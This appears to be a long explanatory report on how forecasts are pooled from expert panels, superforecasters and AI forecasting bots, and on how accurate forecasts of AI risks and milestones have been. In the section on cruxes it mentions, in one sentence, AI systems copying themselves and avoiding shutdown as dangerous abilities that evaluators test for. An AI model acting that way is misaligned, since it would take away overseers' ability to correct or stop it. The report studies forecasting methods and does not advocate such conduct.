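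Each task took 15 minutes: seven and a half to read about it and make an estimate, five to discuss it and two and a half to revise the estimate. The organisers split the experts into two groups that followed the same steps separately. The published data contain estimates from seven people for the two easiest tasks and from five for the other three. The table shows the lowest and highest estimate in each group.

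| Time the fastest human team needed | Group A, before | Group A, after | Group B, before | Group B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 minutes | 27–35% | 28–29% | 25–75% | 25.5–30% |
| 42 minutes | 35–55% | 35–45% | 25–30% | 27–28% |
| 123 minutes | 30–50% | 32–45% | 30% | 30% |
| 244 minutes | 40–60% | 55–60% | 32–35% | 33% |
| 330 minutes | 65–75% | 70–75% | 37–38% | 38% |

Discussion never widened the range of estimates within a group. On the easiest task, one person went from 75% to 30%, the kind of correction the protocol is designed to produce. But five minutes of discussion did not catch every misunderstanding. Murray and colleagues excluded two experts' answers after later conversations confirmed that the experts had misread the question.

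On the 244-minute task, discussion widened the gap between the two groups from 18 points to 25. Group A's average rose from 52% to 58%, while Group B's stayed near 33%. Group A had concluded that a model that can solve hard tasks would greatly help the many criminal groups with limited skills. Group B thought that hacking puzzles are too tidy to show much about real malware development.

This looks like herding, in which people converge because they hear the same opinions rather than because they learn the truth. The evidence is slight because only five people answered the harder tasks, and their groups already differed before discussing them. But even the answers they gave before discussion weren't fully independent, because by the fifth task each group had discussed four others. A member of Group B wrote that the discussion had changed which features of a task seemed important. If SaferAI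 had run only one group, readers could easily have mistaken its close agreement for knowledge.

Under the formula for shared error, if five people's errors have a correlation of 0.3, the variance of the mean's error is 0.44 times one person's. If discussion raises the correlation to 0.7, the ratio rises to 0.76. Discussion then makes the pooled forecast more accurate only if it also reduces each person's error variance by more than 42%.

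Murray and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the discussion step makes answers more accurate. Their own workshop could not test this, since nobody knows the true probabilities. An organiser can at least save the first answers, so that readers can see how much discussion changed them, and run two or more separate groups to check which conclusions depend on who took part.

### Panels that supply numbers for risk models

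The workshop was a pilot for a larger project. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built nine models of AI-assisted attacks. Each model estimates yearly damage as

number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success.

An attack consists of several steps, such as getting into a network and taking control of more of its computers. All of the steps must succeed, so the attack's chance of success is the product of each step's chance of success, given that the earlier steps succeeded.

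A human panel supplied numbers for one of the nine models, in which a gang of about ten people attacks small and medium-sized companies with ransomware. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts and nine accepted. The experts estimated ten parts of the model at five levels of AI capability, which made 50 questions. For each question, they gave four numbers and written reasons. Superforecasters led an online discussion between the two rounds. To limit the work, the organisers left out steps that already had at least an 85% chance of success without AI.

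Since each estimate assumes a given level of AI capability, SaferAI can reuse the answers as models improve. In the pilot, experts likewise put the chance of successful malware at 30–35% with the AI models available at the end of 2024, and at 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest tasks.

Multiplying many estimates compounds any bias the panel shares. Suppose an attack requires five steps, each with a true 50% chance of success, but the whole panel estimates 60% for each. The attack's true chance of success is 3.1%, while the panel's answers imply 7.8%, about two and a half times as much. Panelists who discuss one step at a time won't notice the problem if each answer looks reasonable by itself.

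The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the assumed AI model became more capable. Part of the reason is that a probability can't exceed 100%, but the discussion showed that the experts also disagreed about whether AI would attract new gangs. Some argued that technical skill isn't the main obstacle, because criminals need a reputation and partners. For example, LockBit, a ransomware group, asked its partners for a deposit of one bitcoin.

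Murray and colleagues also tested whether people far from the group's average gave wider ranges, as they might if they took the others' disagreement seriously. The correlation between distance and width averaged 0.38 but ranged from 0.08 for one expert to 0.8 for another, so some outliers were about as confident as people near the middle. They weren't necessarily wrong, since the whole panel could be far from the truth.

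To combine the answers, the researchers fitted a curve to each expert's numbers and ran many simulations. Each simulation picked one expert at random and used that person's answers for every part of the model. This method averages the experts' curves but keeps each expert's answers together, including those of anyone who expects AI to help attackers at every stage. Multiplying those answers gave estimates of enormous damage in a few simulations, and the mean increase in risk was above the middle half of the results. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions.

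### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT tested whether discussion could bring people's forecasts closer together on a much harder subject. Its 169 participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, worked on 59 questions in four stages. They first forecast alone, then discussed the questions in teams of only superforecasters or only experts. In the third stage they worked in mixed teams, and in the fourth the teams debated with one another.

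The private stage comes first so that it records what people thought before anyone influenced them. The separate teams then let each side assemble its best case, and the later stages expose that case to people who start from different assumptions.

Participants could earn money for accurate forecasts on questions that would settle soon, in addition to the bonuses for persuasive reasons and for predicting other people's forecasts. The organisers wanted reasons that made other people's forecasts more accurate. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022), which proposed tournaments of this kind, had argued that bare probabilities convince few people and that policymakers need explanations they can act on. But for events decades away, nobody can yet check whether a persuasive reason made the forecasts better or worse.

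At the end, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median AI expert gave 3%. For extinction from any cause, the medians were 1% for superforecasters and 6% for experts. In percentage points, superforecasters and experts differed most on AI and least on nuclear war.

The Forecasting Research Institute found that few participants changed their minds, even among the most active, although they could earn money by persuading others. Participants who commented on its announcement blamed the format. They exchanged written comments rather than talking, and one recalled often waiting more than a week for a reply, by which time the details had faded from memory. Another suspected that strong team identities had made people stubborn. One participant wrote elsewhere that the discussions became far less productive after a couple of weeks but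 went on for almost three months.

The gap may also partly reflect who took part. About 42% of the experts had been to an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. According to one commenter, 51% of the experts and 19% of the superforecasters dropped out, so the final expert medians may reflect the views of an unusually committed group.

The way a question asks for small probabilities can matter even more. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when people answered in percentages, but about 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds and saw examples of much rarer events. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters, who are more used to such numbers, but the tournament did not test this. If a question's format biases everyone's answers in the same direction, discussion is unlikely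 to reveal the bias.

### Looking for questions that would change minds

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with fewer people and a single subject. Its report, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, calls the project an adversarial collaboration, meaning that opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The organisers recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The concerned group consisted of specialists suggested by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and by others in the effective altruism community. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were specialists.

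The question was also broader than the XPT's. Participants estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning either extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31 hours.

| Group | Median at the start | Median at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |
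| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |

Some of this small movement had causes outside the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap.

The participants then looked for cruxes, which are questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change people's forecasts for 2100. For each candidate, people estimated how likely the event was and what they would believe about the long-run risk if it happened and if it didn't. In one illustration from the report, a concerned person who puts the long-run risk at 25% thinks some event has a 20% chance of happening. That person would lower their risk forecast to 6.2% if the event happened and raise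 it to 29.7% if it didn't.

A question can matter a great deal to both sides without being likely to bring them together. Suppose the concerned side gives an event probability a and would raise its forecast of catastrophe by C points if the event happened rather than not. The sceptical side gives it probability b and would raise its forecast by S points. If the event's real chance is halfway between a and b, and the concerned side stays higher either way, the gap should shrink on average by

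½(a − b)(C + S).

If both sides think the event equally likely, a − b is zero and nobody should expect the gap to shrink. With a = 60%, b = 20%, C = 15 points and S = 2 points, the expected reduction is 3.4 points. A good crux is therefore an event to which the two sides assign different probabilities and that would change their minds.

One of the best cruxes the participants found was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by 2030 that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 points to 21.5, or by about 5%, because the sceptics would become more worried if such abilities appeared and the concerned group would become less worried if they didn't.

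That figure is for one question, and several questions together might explain more. The institute doesn't know how much more, because it didn't ask how the answers to different questions were related. The figure also depends on people's predictions of how they will react, which may be wrong.

Most of the disagreement was about what happens later. Both groups thought AI would very likely outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% for the concerned group and 90% for the sceptics. But the concerned group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The concerned group gave a 40% chance to a wider set of very bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%.

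The groups also started from different assumptions. The sceptics expected change to be slow and distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The concerned group gave more weight to such arguments and pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of others. Both groups said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their peers had changed their minds by 2030. Learning from peers in this way is sensible if they have found new evidence, but it would spread an error just as easily.

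### One forecast or two?

When two groups' forecasts are this far apart, the choice of formula largely determines the pooled forecast. The table uses each group's median as a single forecast and weights the two groups equally.

| Groups | Lower median | Higher median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT, extinction | 0.38% | 3% | 1.7% | 1.1% |
| Adversarial collaboration, existential catastrophe | 0.12% | 20% | 10.1% | 1.7% |

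The two pools are fairly close for the XPT, but one is six times the other for the adversarial collaboration. The median of all 22 people's forecasts is no better. If every sceptic's forecast is below every concerned participant's, the median is halfway between the highest sceptic's forecast and the lowest concerned participant's, so it depends entirely on the two least typical people.

The pooled forecast also depends on whom the organisers recruit. They chose 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants to study disagreement, not because informed opinion divides equally. Recruiting 22 sceptics and 11 concerned participants would have lowered the mean from 10.1% to 6.7% without any new information about AI.

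Pooling can still make sense. If the two sides are like rival models, only one of which can be right, an outsider who has no idea which one it is should act on the mean of about 10%, even though few people in either group would give that forecast. But weighting the sides equally is then a judgement about how much to trust each, and the outsider may have reasons to weight them differently.

It is better to publish the two medians separately, with the main reasons for each, and to pool them only when a decision depends on the pooled figure, which is often not the case. Some of the sceptics called even a 1% risk high, and when the XPT's organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among existential risks, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. If a safety measure is worthwhile whenever the risk is above 0.1%, both groups in the adversarial collaboration have a reason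 to support it. If it is worthwhile only above 5%, the groups disagree, and the mean of their forecasts is above 5% while the geometric mean of odds is below it. The organiser then has to say which formula and weights produced the pooled forecast, because whether the measure appears worthwhile depends on them.

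## Adding AI systems to the pool of forecasters

Organisers can add forecasts from AI systems to a human pool, or build a pool from AI systems alone. These systems are built on large language models, which write text in response to instructions called a prompt. One model can produce a thousand forecasts almost as easily as one, so the number of forecasts is a poor measure of how much evidence a pool contains.

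### From a question to a probability

The bots that Metaculus runs itself show the basic method. Each bot searches the internet and puts a summary of the news into a prompt of about 30 lines, along with the question and its settlement rule. The prompt also includes a reminder that the world usually changes slowly. The model writes down how much time is left, what the outcome would be if nothing changed, one way the answer could be no and one way it could be yes, and then gives a probability. The bot repeats this five times and submits a pooled answer.

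The five answers differ because a language model picks its words partly at random. Pooling the answers reduces the effect of a single odd one, but if the search missed an important announcement, all five share the resulting error.

More elaborate systems also vary the model. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes Cassi AI's system, which splits a question into smaller ones, searches for information on each and filters out old or irrelevant material. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reads their reasoning and writes the final forecast. Unlike a median, this last step has no fixed formula, so nobody can know beforehand how much each forecast will count.

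Models can also discuss a question with each other, as a human panel does. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, cites a study in which discussion improved accuracy among different models but not among copies of one model.

### How similar are the models' errors?

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, measured the correlation between AI models' forecasting errors on 568 settled Metaculus questions. GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, models from three different companies, each gave probabilities without searching the internet. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and 0.78 after Spiro removed questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training.

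Under the formula for shared error, the average of three such models has 85% of one model's error variance, and adding more models could not reduce it below 77%. All three also overestimated the probability of "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average.

Only part of the 0.77 correlation reflects shared bias, because Spiro measured errors from the outcome, 1 or 0, which includes surprises that no forecaster could have foreseen. The errors of two people who said 50% on every question would have a correlation of 1. Spiro cites correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between people, but those come from earlier research, so the comparison is rough.

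Pooling different models still works better than repeatedly running the best one. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) tested pools of five forecasts from a set of five models, with at most three forecasts from any one model. It scored all 101 possible combinations on 113 yes-or-no questions. The best pool had two forecasts from a model specially trained for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

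Grok 4 ranked only third in accuracy by itself, but leaving it out lowered the pool's score by about 1.7 points on a scale where a 50% forecast scores 0 and a perfect one scores 100. Leaving out GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1, because their forecasts were so alike that one could replace the other. Aitchison and colleagues, who work for the forecasting company Mantic, chose the best pool using the same questions they scored it on, and they give no confidence intervals, so the exact gains are doubtful.

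An organiser can also learn the weights from settled questions. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) collected forecasts from 15 models on questions from Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money. He fitted the models' weights on 160 older questions and tested them on 94 that settled after the last model's training data ended. The weighted pool had a better Brier score than the mean, the median or any individual model.

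Old questions can also overstate a model's skill, because it may have learned the outcomes in training. In Douven's data, the advantage of the leading commercial models over small ones was 35.8% at first but only 8.9% on the 94 newer questions. Weighting models by their scores on old questions may therefore reward memory rather than forecasting skill.

### Pools of people and models

Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) gave early evidence in *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* that a pool of models could rival a human crowd. They asked 12 models 31 yes-or-no questions, three times each, from a Metaculus tournament with 925 human forecasters, and took the median of the models' forecasts. The pool did better than forecasting 50% on every question, which GPT-4 alone had failed to do convincingly in an earlier study, and its accuracy was not statistically different from the human crowd's.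 With only 31 questions, there could still be a sizeable difference in either direction.

In the study's second experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues showed two models from 2023, GPT-4 and Claude 2, the human median and let them revise their forecasts. This made the models 17% to 28% more accurate, but a simple average of the human and machine forecasts was more accurate still. It is therefore better to collect the two forecasts separately and combine them with a formula than to have the model revise its forecast after seeing the human median.

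Averaging helps only if the weaker forecast is good enough or different enough. Suppose the better forecast has an expected squared error of 1, the weaker one has k², and their errors have correlation r. The expected squared error of their average is

(1 + k² + 2rk)/4,

which is below 1 when k² + 2rk is less than 3. With r = 0.3, the weaker forecast can have just over twice the squared error of the better one and still improve the average. With r = 0.8, it can have only about 23% more.

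The organiser should pool the AI forecasts first and then combine the result with the human crowd's forecast. If all the forecasts went into a single median, ten bots would barely change the result from 400 people, while a thousand automated runs would largely determine it.

People may also consult a model before they forecast. A preregistered study cited in the 2026 survey found that AI assistance made people's forecasts more accurate, even when the researchers had instructed the assistant to be overconfident. But if most of a crowd uses the same few models, the human forecasts already contain the models' errors, and adding the models' own forecasts to the pool counts those errors twice.

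Spiro tested whether AI models had influenced crowd forecasts, using 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The crowd moved towards the models' forecasts, but no more than its general movement towards the truth would explain. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence as large as the one it estimated. It also measured the crowd's later view by the first forecast after 1 February 2023, when few people had used such tools for long.

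### FutureEval

Metaculus has tested bots against its Pro forecasters since 2024, in a series now called FutureEval. In the spring 2026 tournament, 173 bots forecast 297 scored questions, and ten Pros answered 99 of them. The Pros had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots had the last 90 minutes of that period and could not see the Pros' answers.

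Metaculus chose the ten bots for the team by their total scores on the questions that the Pros did not answer. Choosing them by their scores on the 99 shared questions would have favoured bots that were lucky on those questions and made the team look too strong. For yes-or-no questions, Metaculus pooled each team's forecasts by taking the plain median.

For each question, the bot team's head-to-head score is

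100 × ln(bot team's probability / Pro team's probability),

where both probabilities are for the outcome that happened. If the bots gave it 60% and the Pros 66%, the score is −9.5. Zero means that the teams did equally well.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
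| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

A score of −20 means that when the Pros gave the actual outcome a 60% chance, the bots typically gave it 49%. With a score of −1.25, the bots would have given it just over 59%. The spring interval includes zero, so the Pros' lead could be luck. Scores varied so much between questions that distinguishing a gap of 1.25 from zero would take roughly 800 questions instead of 99.

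The Pros did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. Individually, nine of the ten Pros still outscored every bot. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a score of −0.26 for the next season's bot team, again not significantly different from zero. By then, only four of the ten Pros outscored every bot. The improvement since spring was also too small to distinguish from chance.

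### Why adding more bots made the pool worse

In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pros, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Scores fell as teams grew beyond ten bots, then levelled off at about 50. In summer, a pool of all 274 bots scored −12.08, compared with −0.26 for the top ten.

Metaculus added bots from best score to worst, so each new bot tended to be weaker than those already in the team. If the bots' errors are as correlated as those in Spiro's study, the first few bots remove most of the error that averaging can remove. After that, adding a weaker bot mostly adds its errors to the average.

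For example, suppose ten good bots each have an error variance of 1, another 160 weaker bots each have a variance of 2, and any two bots' errors have a correlation of 0.7. The mean of the ten has an error variance of 0.73, but the mean of all 170 has a variance of 1.36. Taking the median instead doesn't solve the problem, because most of the forecasts near the middle come from weak bots.

This differs from the earlier result for people on Metaculus, where no small group chosen by reputation clearly beat the whole crowd. People's errors are probably less alike than bots' errors, so even a mediocre forecaster can offset another's mistake. A large human crowd also benefits from frequent updates, an advantage that disappears when all the bots answer in the same 90 minutes.

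The size of the team therefore matters less than which systems are in it. The evidence favours a few strong systems, preferably built on different models, over an open pool that weights every bot equally.

### The Metaculus Cup

People and AI systems compete in the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that people took the first two places in spring 2026 and a system from the company Preseen came third. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems came first, second and fifth in the summer Cup.

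Rankings in an open contest also depend on how many questions each entrant answers. One of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd of 1,130 in the spring Cup. But *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's analyses, adds that it was also 33rd among the 54 entrants who forecast more than three quarters of the questions. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with Preseen, compares recent Cup results to exhibition matches rather than strict head-to-head tests.

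### ForecastBench

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench compares AI systems with superforecasters on two kinds of question. Half come from forecasting sites and prediction markets, and the institute generates the other half from data series such as share prices. In July 2026, the institute announced that several systems had probably matched superforecasters. Cassi AI's system ranked highest and was the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on market questions.

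Parity here means the difference between the two was not statistically significant. For Cassi's system, the p-value was 0.41, so a difference that large would often arise by chance between equally accurate forecasters. The institute considers the results more consistent with parity than with AI superiority.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' forecasts, objects to how the comparison measures human forecasters. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the superforecasters answered once, in July 2024, and worked largely alone, although they usually work in teams and update their forecasts often. The AI systems have since answered other questions, and the institute adjusts the scores for difficulty to make them comparable. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds one forecaster's concern that, with so many AI entries, one will eventually pass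 the human score by chance.

In its July announcement, the institute had already acknowledged that the human forecasts were old and promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. A new round would update the baseline, but the superforecasters would still be at a disadvantage if they again worked alone and answered only once. Good Judgment also cited the Pros' large lead on Metaculus as evidence in favor of human forecasters, but it did so before Metaculus published the spring results.

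Another objection is that the AI systems may be copying the market prices that ForecastBench supplies with market questions. In an earlier test by the institute, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. The July announcement did not address this objection.

*The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined the question using the benchmark's public data. The institute runs its own baseline models with and without the market price. They typically scored 51.5 on the benchmark's index without the price and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would have scored 70.9, and always answering 50% scores 50. Those baseline models therefore added nothing to the price. The best outside systems score higher than the baseline models, but the scores can't show whether a forecast close to the market price came from copying or from good independent research. The superforecasters also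 saw the prices.

An organiser who already has the market price needs to know whether an AI forecast mostly repeats it, because such a forecast adds little to the pool.

### Long-range, conditional and AI questions

All of the spring FutureEval questions settled by the end of May 2026, and most of the ForecastBench questions that have settled also had short horizons. Accuracy on these questions doesn't show that a model can predict when AI will replace most workers. The XPT had the same problem with human forecasters, whose short-run accuracy didn't show which long-run forecasts to trust.

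Risk models and searches for cruxes both depend on conditional questions. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on these questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier. Specialists expected gradual improvement but thought the systems were still behind the best superforecasters.

There is even less evidence on how well AI systems forecast questions about AI itself. The spring tournament included some of these questions, such as whether the American AI company Anthropic would be a designated supply chain risk on 1 May 2026. But Metaculus broke down its results by question type, not by subject, and the institute's July announcement separated only market questions from data questions. A bot could therefore have a good average because it forecasts things like petrol prices well, even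 if it forecasts AI milestones badly.

Models may be particularly weak on these questions because their training data end months before they make a forecast. Unless their search finds the latest results, they will judge the next benchmark score by outdated systems. They may also share the human crowd's biases because they learned from what people wrote. Spiro compared the models' average errors in each of five subjects with those of the Metaculus crowd. The correlation was 0.87 for questions that resolved before ChatGPT's release and −0.28 for later ones, but neither figure is reliable with only five subjects.

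Organisers could collect better evidence by saving human and AI forecasts separately for each question about AI. Once enough questions have settled, they could measure how accurate each pool was and how often both were wrong in the same direction, and use the results to choose the weights.

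## How accurate pooled forecasts of AI milestones have been

An analyst can test a crowd's calibration by grouping settled yes-or-no questions by their pooled forecast, such as 20% to 40%, and plotting the share of events that happened in each group against the group's average forecast. If the crowd is well calibrated, the points on this calibration curve lie near the diagonal, where the two numbers are equal. If events given 10% happen 25% of the time and events given 90% happen 75% of the time, the crowd is overconfident. If events happen more often than forecast at every level, the crowd is biased towards "no".

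To check forecasts of quantities, the analyst counts how often the outcome falls inside the stated range. An 80% range, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, should contain the outcome 80% of the time. The table shows two ways that ranges can fall short of that rate, assuming that errors follow a bell curve.

| Crowd | Outcome below the range | Inside | Above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well calibrated | 10% | 80% | 10% |
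| Unbiased, but ranges half as wide as they should be | 26% | 48% | 26% |
| Right width, but centred one standard deviation too low | 1% | 60% | 39% |

Bias and overconfidence both lower the share of outcomes that fall inside the forecast range, so the analyst also has to count the misses on each side to tell them apart. For a more detailed test, the analyst records the percentile of the pooled curve at which each outcome fell. If the crowd is calibrated, these percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 100. Bias shifts them towards one end, and overconfidence clusters them at both ends.

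A crowd's forecasts can be calibrated but uninformative, so analysts also compare them with simple rules. If a benchmark score rose from 25% to 35% last year, a no-change rule forecasts 35% for next year and a straight trend line forecasts 45%. These rules are harder to beat than they look. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), a survey of AI researchers, cites a long study in which political experts did worse than crude extrapolation. It also notes that AI performance in areas such as game playing and computer vision has followed regular trends, which experts could use in their forecasts.

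### How little twenty AI questions show

Suppose a crowd gives each of 20 events a 30% chance, and 12 of them happen. If the events are unrelated, a calibrated crowd would see 12 or more only about once in 200 such sets, so this crowd's forecasts were almost certainly too low.

But if any two outcomes have a correlation of r, the n questions provide only as much information about calibration as

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

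unrelated ones. With r = 0.5, the 20 questions count as 20/10.5, or about 1.9. The standard deviation of the number of events that happen rises from 2.0 to 6.6. Twelve events are then less than one standard deviation above the expected six, which is easily luck.

Adding more questions of the same kind hardly helps. With r = 0.5, a thousand of them count as only about two unrelated questions, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r. Spreading questions over time helps much more. Twenty questions, four in each of five years, count as eight unrelated ones if outcomes have a correlation of 0.5 within a year and none between years.

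The 0.5 figure is only an illustration, but Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in the AI Digest's 2025 survey are quite strongly correlated, perhaps because they reflect the same underlying ability.

### Selection, ceilings and disputed outcomes

The questions that have settled so far aren't a random sample. Suppose an organiser asks in 2025 about ten milestones with a deadline of 2030, and a calibrated crowd gives each 50%. If three happen by late 2026, they settle as yes, but the other seven can't settle as no until the 2030 deadline. Anyone who scores only the settled questions will see that all three milestones happened and conclude that the crowd was too cautious.

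Questions about the highest score reached by a given date have the same problem. A new record can immediately prove a forecast too low, but nothing can prove it too high before the deadline. Early results therefore always make forecasters look too cautious.

Ceilings also distort the record. A forecast of 88% for a benchmark can be at most 12 points too low, while a forecast of 10% can be 90 points too low. Errors may therefore shrink as scores approach the maximum, even if the crowd hasn't become better at forecasting. Other tests run out of hard tasks. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra points out on the blog Planned Obsolescence that METR would need new tasks to measure accurately whether a model can do software work that takes people 24 hours.

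A forecast's measured accuracy can depend as much on the rule for settling the question as on the forecast itself. In August 2023, researchers reported a score of 84.3% on MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics problems, using a version of GPT-4 that could run code. Six weeks earlier, the best score under a rule that banned calculators was 69.6%. In the discussion under Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023), a reader pointed out that the text of a Metaculus question on MATH didn't mention the ban. A reply defended the ban, arguing that trying a thousand candidate answers by computer tests very little mathematical reasoning.

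### The first benchmark forecasts

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy, to predict the best scores on four benchmarks. The first deadline was 30 June 2022.

| Benchmark | Pooled forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (school, college and professional exams) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
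| Something Something v2 (recognising actions in videos) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-10 (pictures altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The MATH and MMLU results were above the crowd's 90% ranges, but progress on classifying altered images was slower than forecast.

On the day of the deadline, a model called Minerva raised the MATH record from about 7% to 50.3%. Had the deadline been a day earlier, the median forecast of 12.7% would have been too high, so the crowd's narrow range was a clearer mistake than its low median. The crowd had reason to allow for a sudden jump because few teams had yet tried the benchmark.

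Low pay may have contributed, since the prizes came to about $20 per person for each question. Hypermind's website also limited how wide a range people could enter. But Steinhardt paid Samotsvety about $2,500 for a MATH forecast without that limit, and the score in June 2022 was already at about the 75th percentile of that group's forecast for 2026.

Steinhardt entered the next round himself. For June 2023, the outcome was at the 41st percentile of his forecast distribution for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, and he judged that the Metaculus crowd had done slightly better than he had. Hypermind's range contained the MATH result, but the MMLU result was again far outside it. Hypermind's forecasters had about a month longer to answer than Steinhardt and the Metaculus crowd. They also had Steinhardt's written warning that their median of 72.5% was below the 74.2% he expected from just combining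 two existing models' strengths.

A reader asked whether Hypermind's pool still contained forecasts from the year before. If it did, giving the older forecasts less weight would have reduced the error. Another reader had skipped the MMLU question because he already knew GPT-4's unpublished score, which shows how a pool can lose its best-informed member.

### Metaculus's record on AI questions

In 2023, Metaculus scored its forecasts on 64 yes-or-no questions and 88 questions about quantities or dates, all related to AI. For the second group, it used the continuous ranked probability score, which treats a probability curve as many yes-or-no forecasts, such as whether the result will be 50 or less, and averages their Brier scores. Lower is better for both measures.

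| Forecast | Brier score, yes-or-no | Ranked score, quantities and dates |
|---|---|---|
| Community Prediction | 0.207 | 0.096 |
| Metaculus Prediction | 0.182 | 0.103 |
| Uninformed forecast | 0.25 | 0.172 |

The uninformed forecast is 50% for a yes-or-no question and a flat curve for a quantity. Metaculus was responding to a claim, based on a Brier score of 0.237 for a subset of the questions, that its crowd did little better than chance on AI. A score of 0.207 isn't necessarily bad, because hard questions can produce poor scores without any error of judgement. Someone who gives a 29% chance to events that happen 29% of the time also scores about 0.207.

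Metaculus tested calibration by simulating outcomes as if every average Community Prediction were exactly right. Nearly a quarter of the simulated sets produced a worse Brier score than the real outcomes did. The record is therefore consistent with good calibration, but also with moderate errors. The simulation treated the questions as independent. Allowing for related outcomes would make luck a bigger factor and the test even less able to detect poor calibration.

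The Metaculus Prediction, which extremized forecasts, did better than the other pool on yes-or-no questions but worse on quantities. A Metaculus researcher explained to a reader that the crowd had been overconfident on its worst quantity questions and that extremizing had increased that overconfidence.

Prieto (2023), in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, looked for bias in the crowd's forecasts on 69 settled questions, out of 111 that Open Philanthropy had commissioned. Across all 69, the outcomes were spread evenly over the percentiles of the pooled curve, as they should be. But when Prieto divided the questions by subject, he found two biases that had cancelled out in the overall test: the crowd had underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated supercomputer power and the number of new research papers.

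A Metaculus employee asked Prieto whether the difference between subjects was a real bias or a statistical accident. Some of the measures had little to do with AI progress. The fastest supercomputers, for example, mostly run scientific simulations. Most of the questions also closed before or soon after ChatGPT's release, so the pattern may not describe today's forecasters.

The evidence of overconfidence is clearer. When an outcome was below the crowd's median, it was more likely to be below the 10th percentile than between the 10th and the 50th. If the crowd were calibrated, it would be four times as likely to be between the 10th and the 50th as below the 10th. Overconfidence could also appear when outcomes were above the median. For COCO, a test of finding objects in pictures, the crowd's median forecast of the June 2021 record was 57.4, and the middle half of its distribution ran from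 57.3 to 57.6. A new paper raised the record to 58.7, which was only 1.3 points above the median but at the 97th percentile of the distribution.

About 70% of the tournament forecasts beat a flat curve. The average log score was 0.70, on a scale where a flat curve scores zero, compared with 2.17 for all quantity questions on the site. Prieto found no sign that larger crowds did better, but every crowd had 25 to 100 members, and adding more helps little because forecasters share errors.

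In an earlier Metaculus contest, by contrast, the pooled forecasts of strong forecasters and AI safety specialists appear to have been too cautious on the 23 yes-or-no questions that later resolved. Roughly doubling the log odds would have fit the outcomes best, but Prieto calls this very weak evidence because there were so few questions.

### The XPT's settled questions

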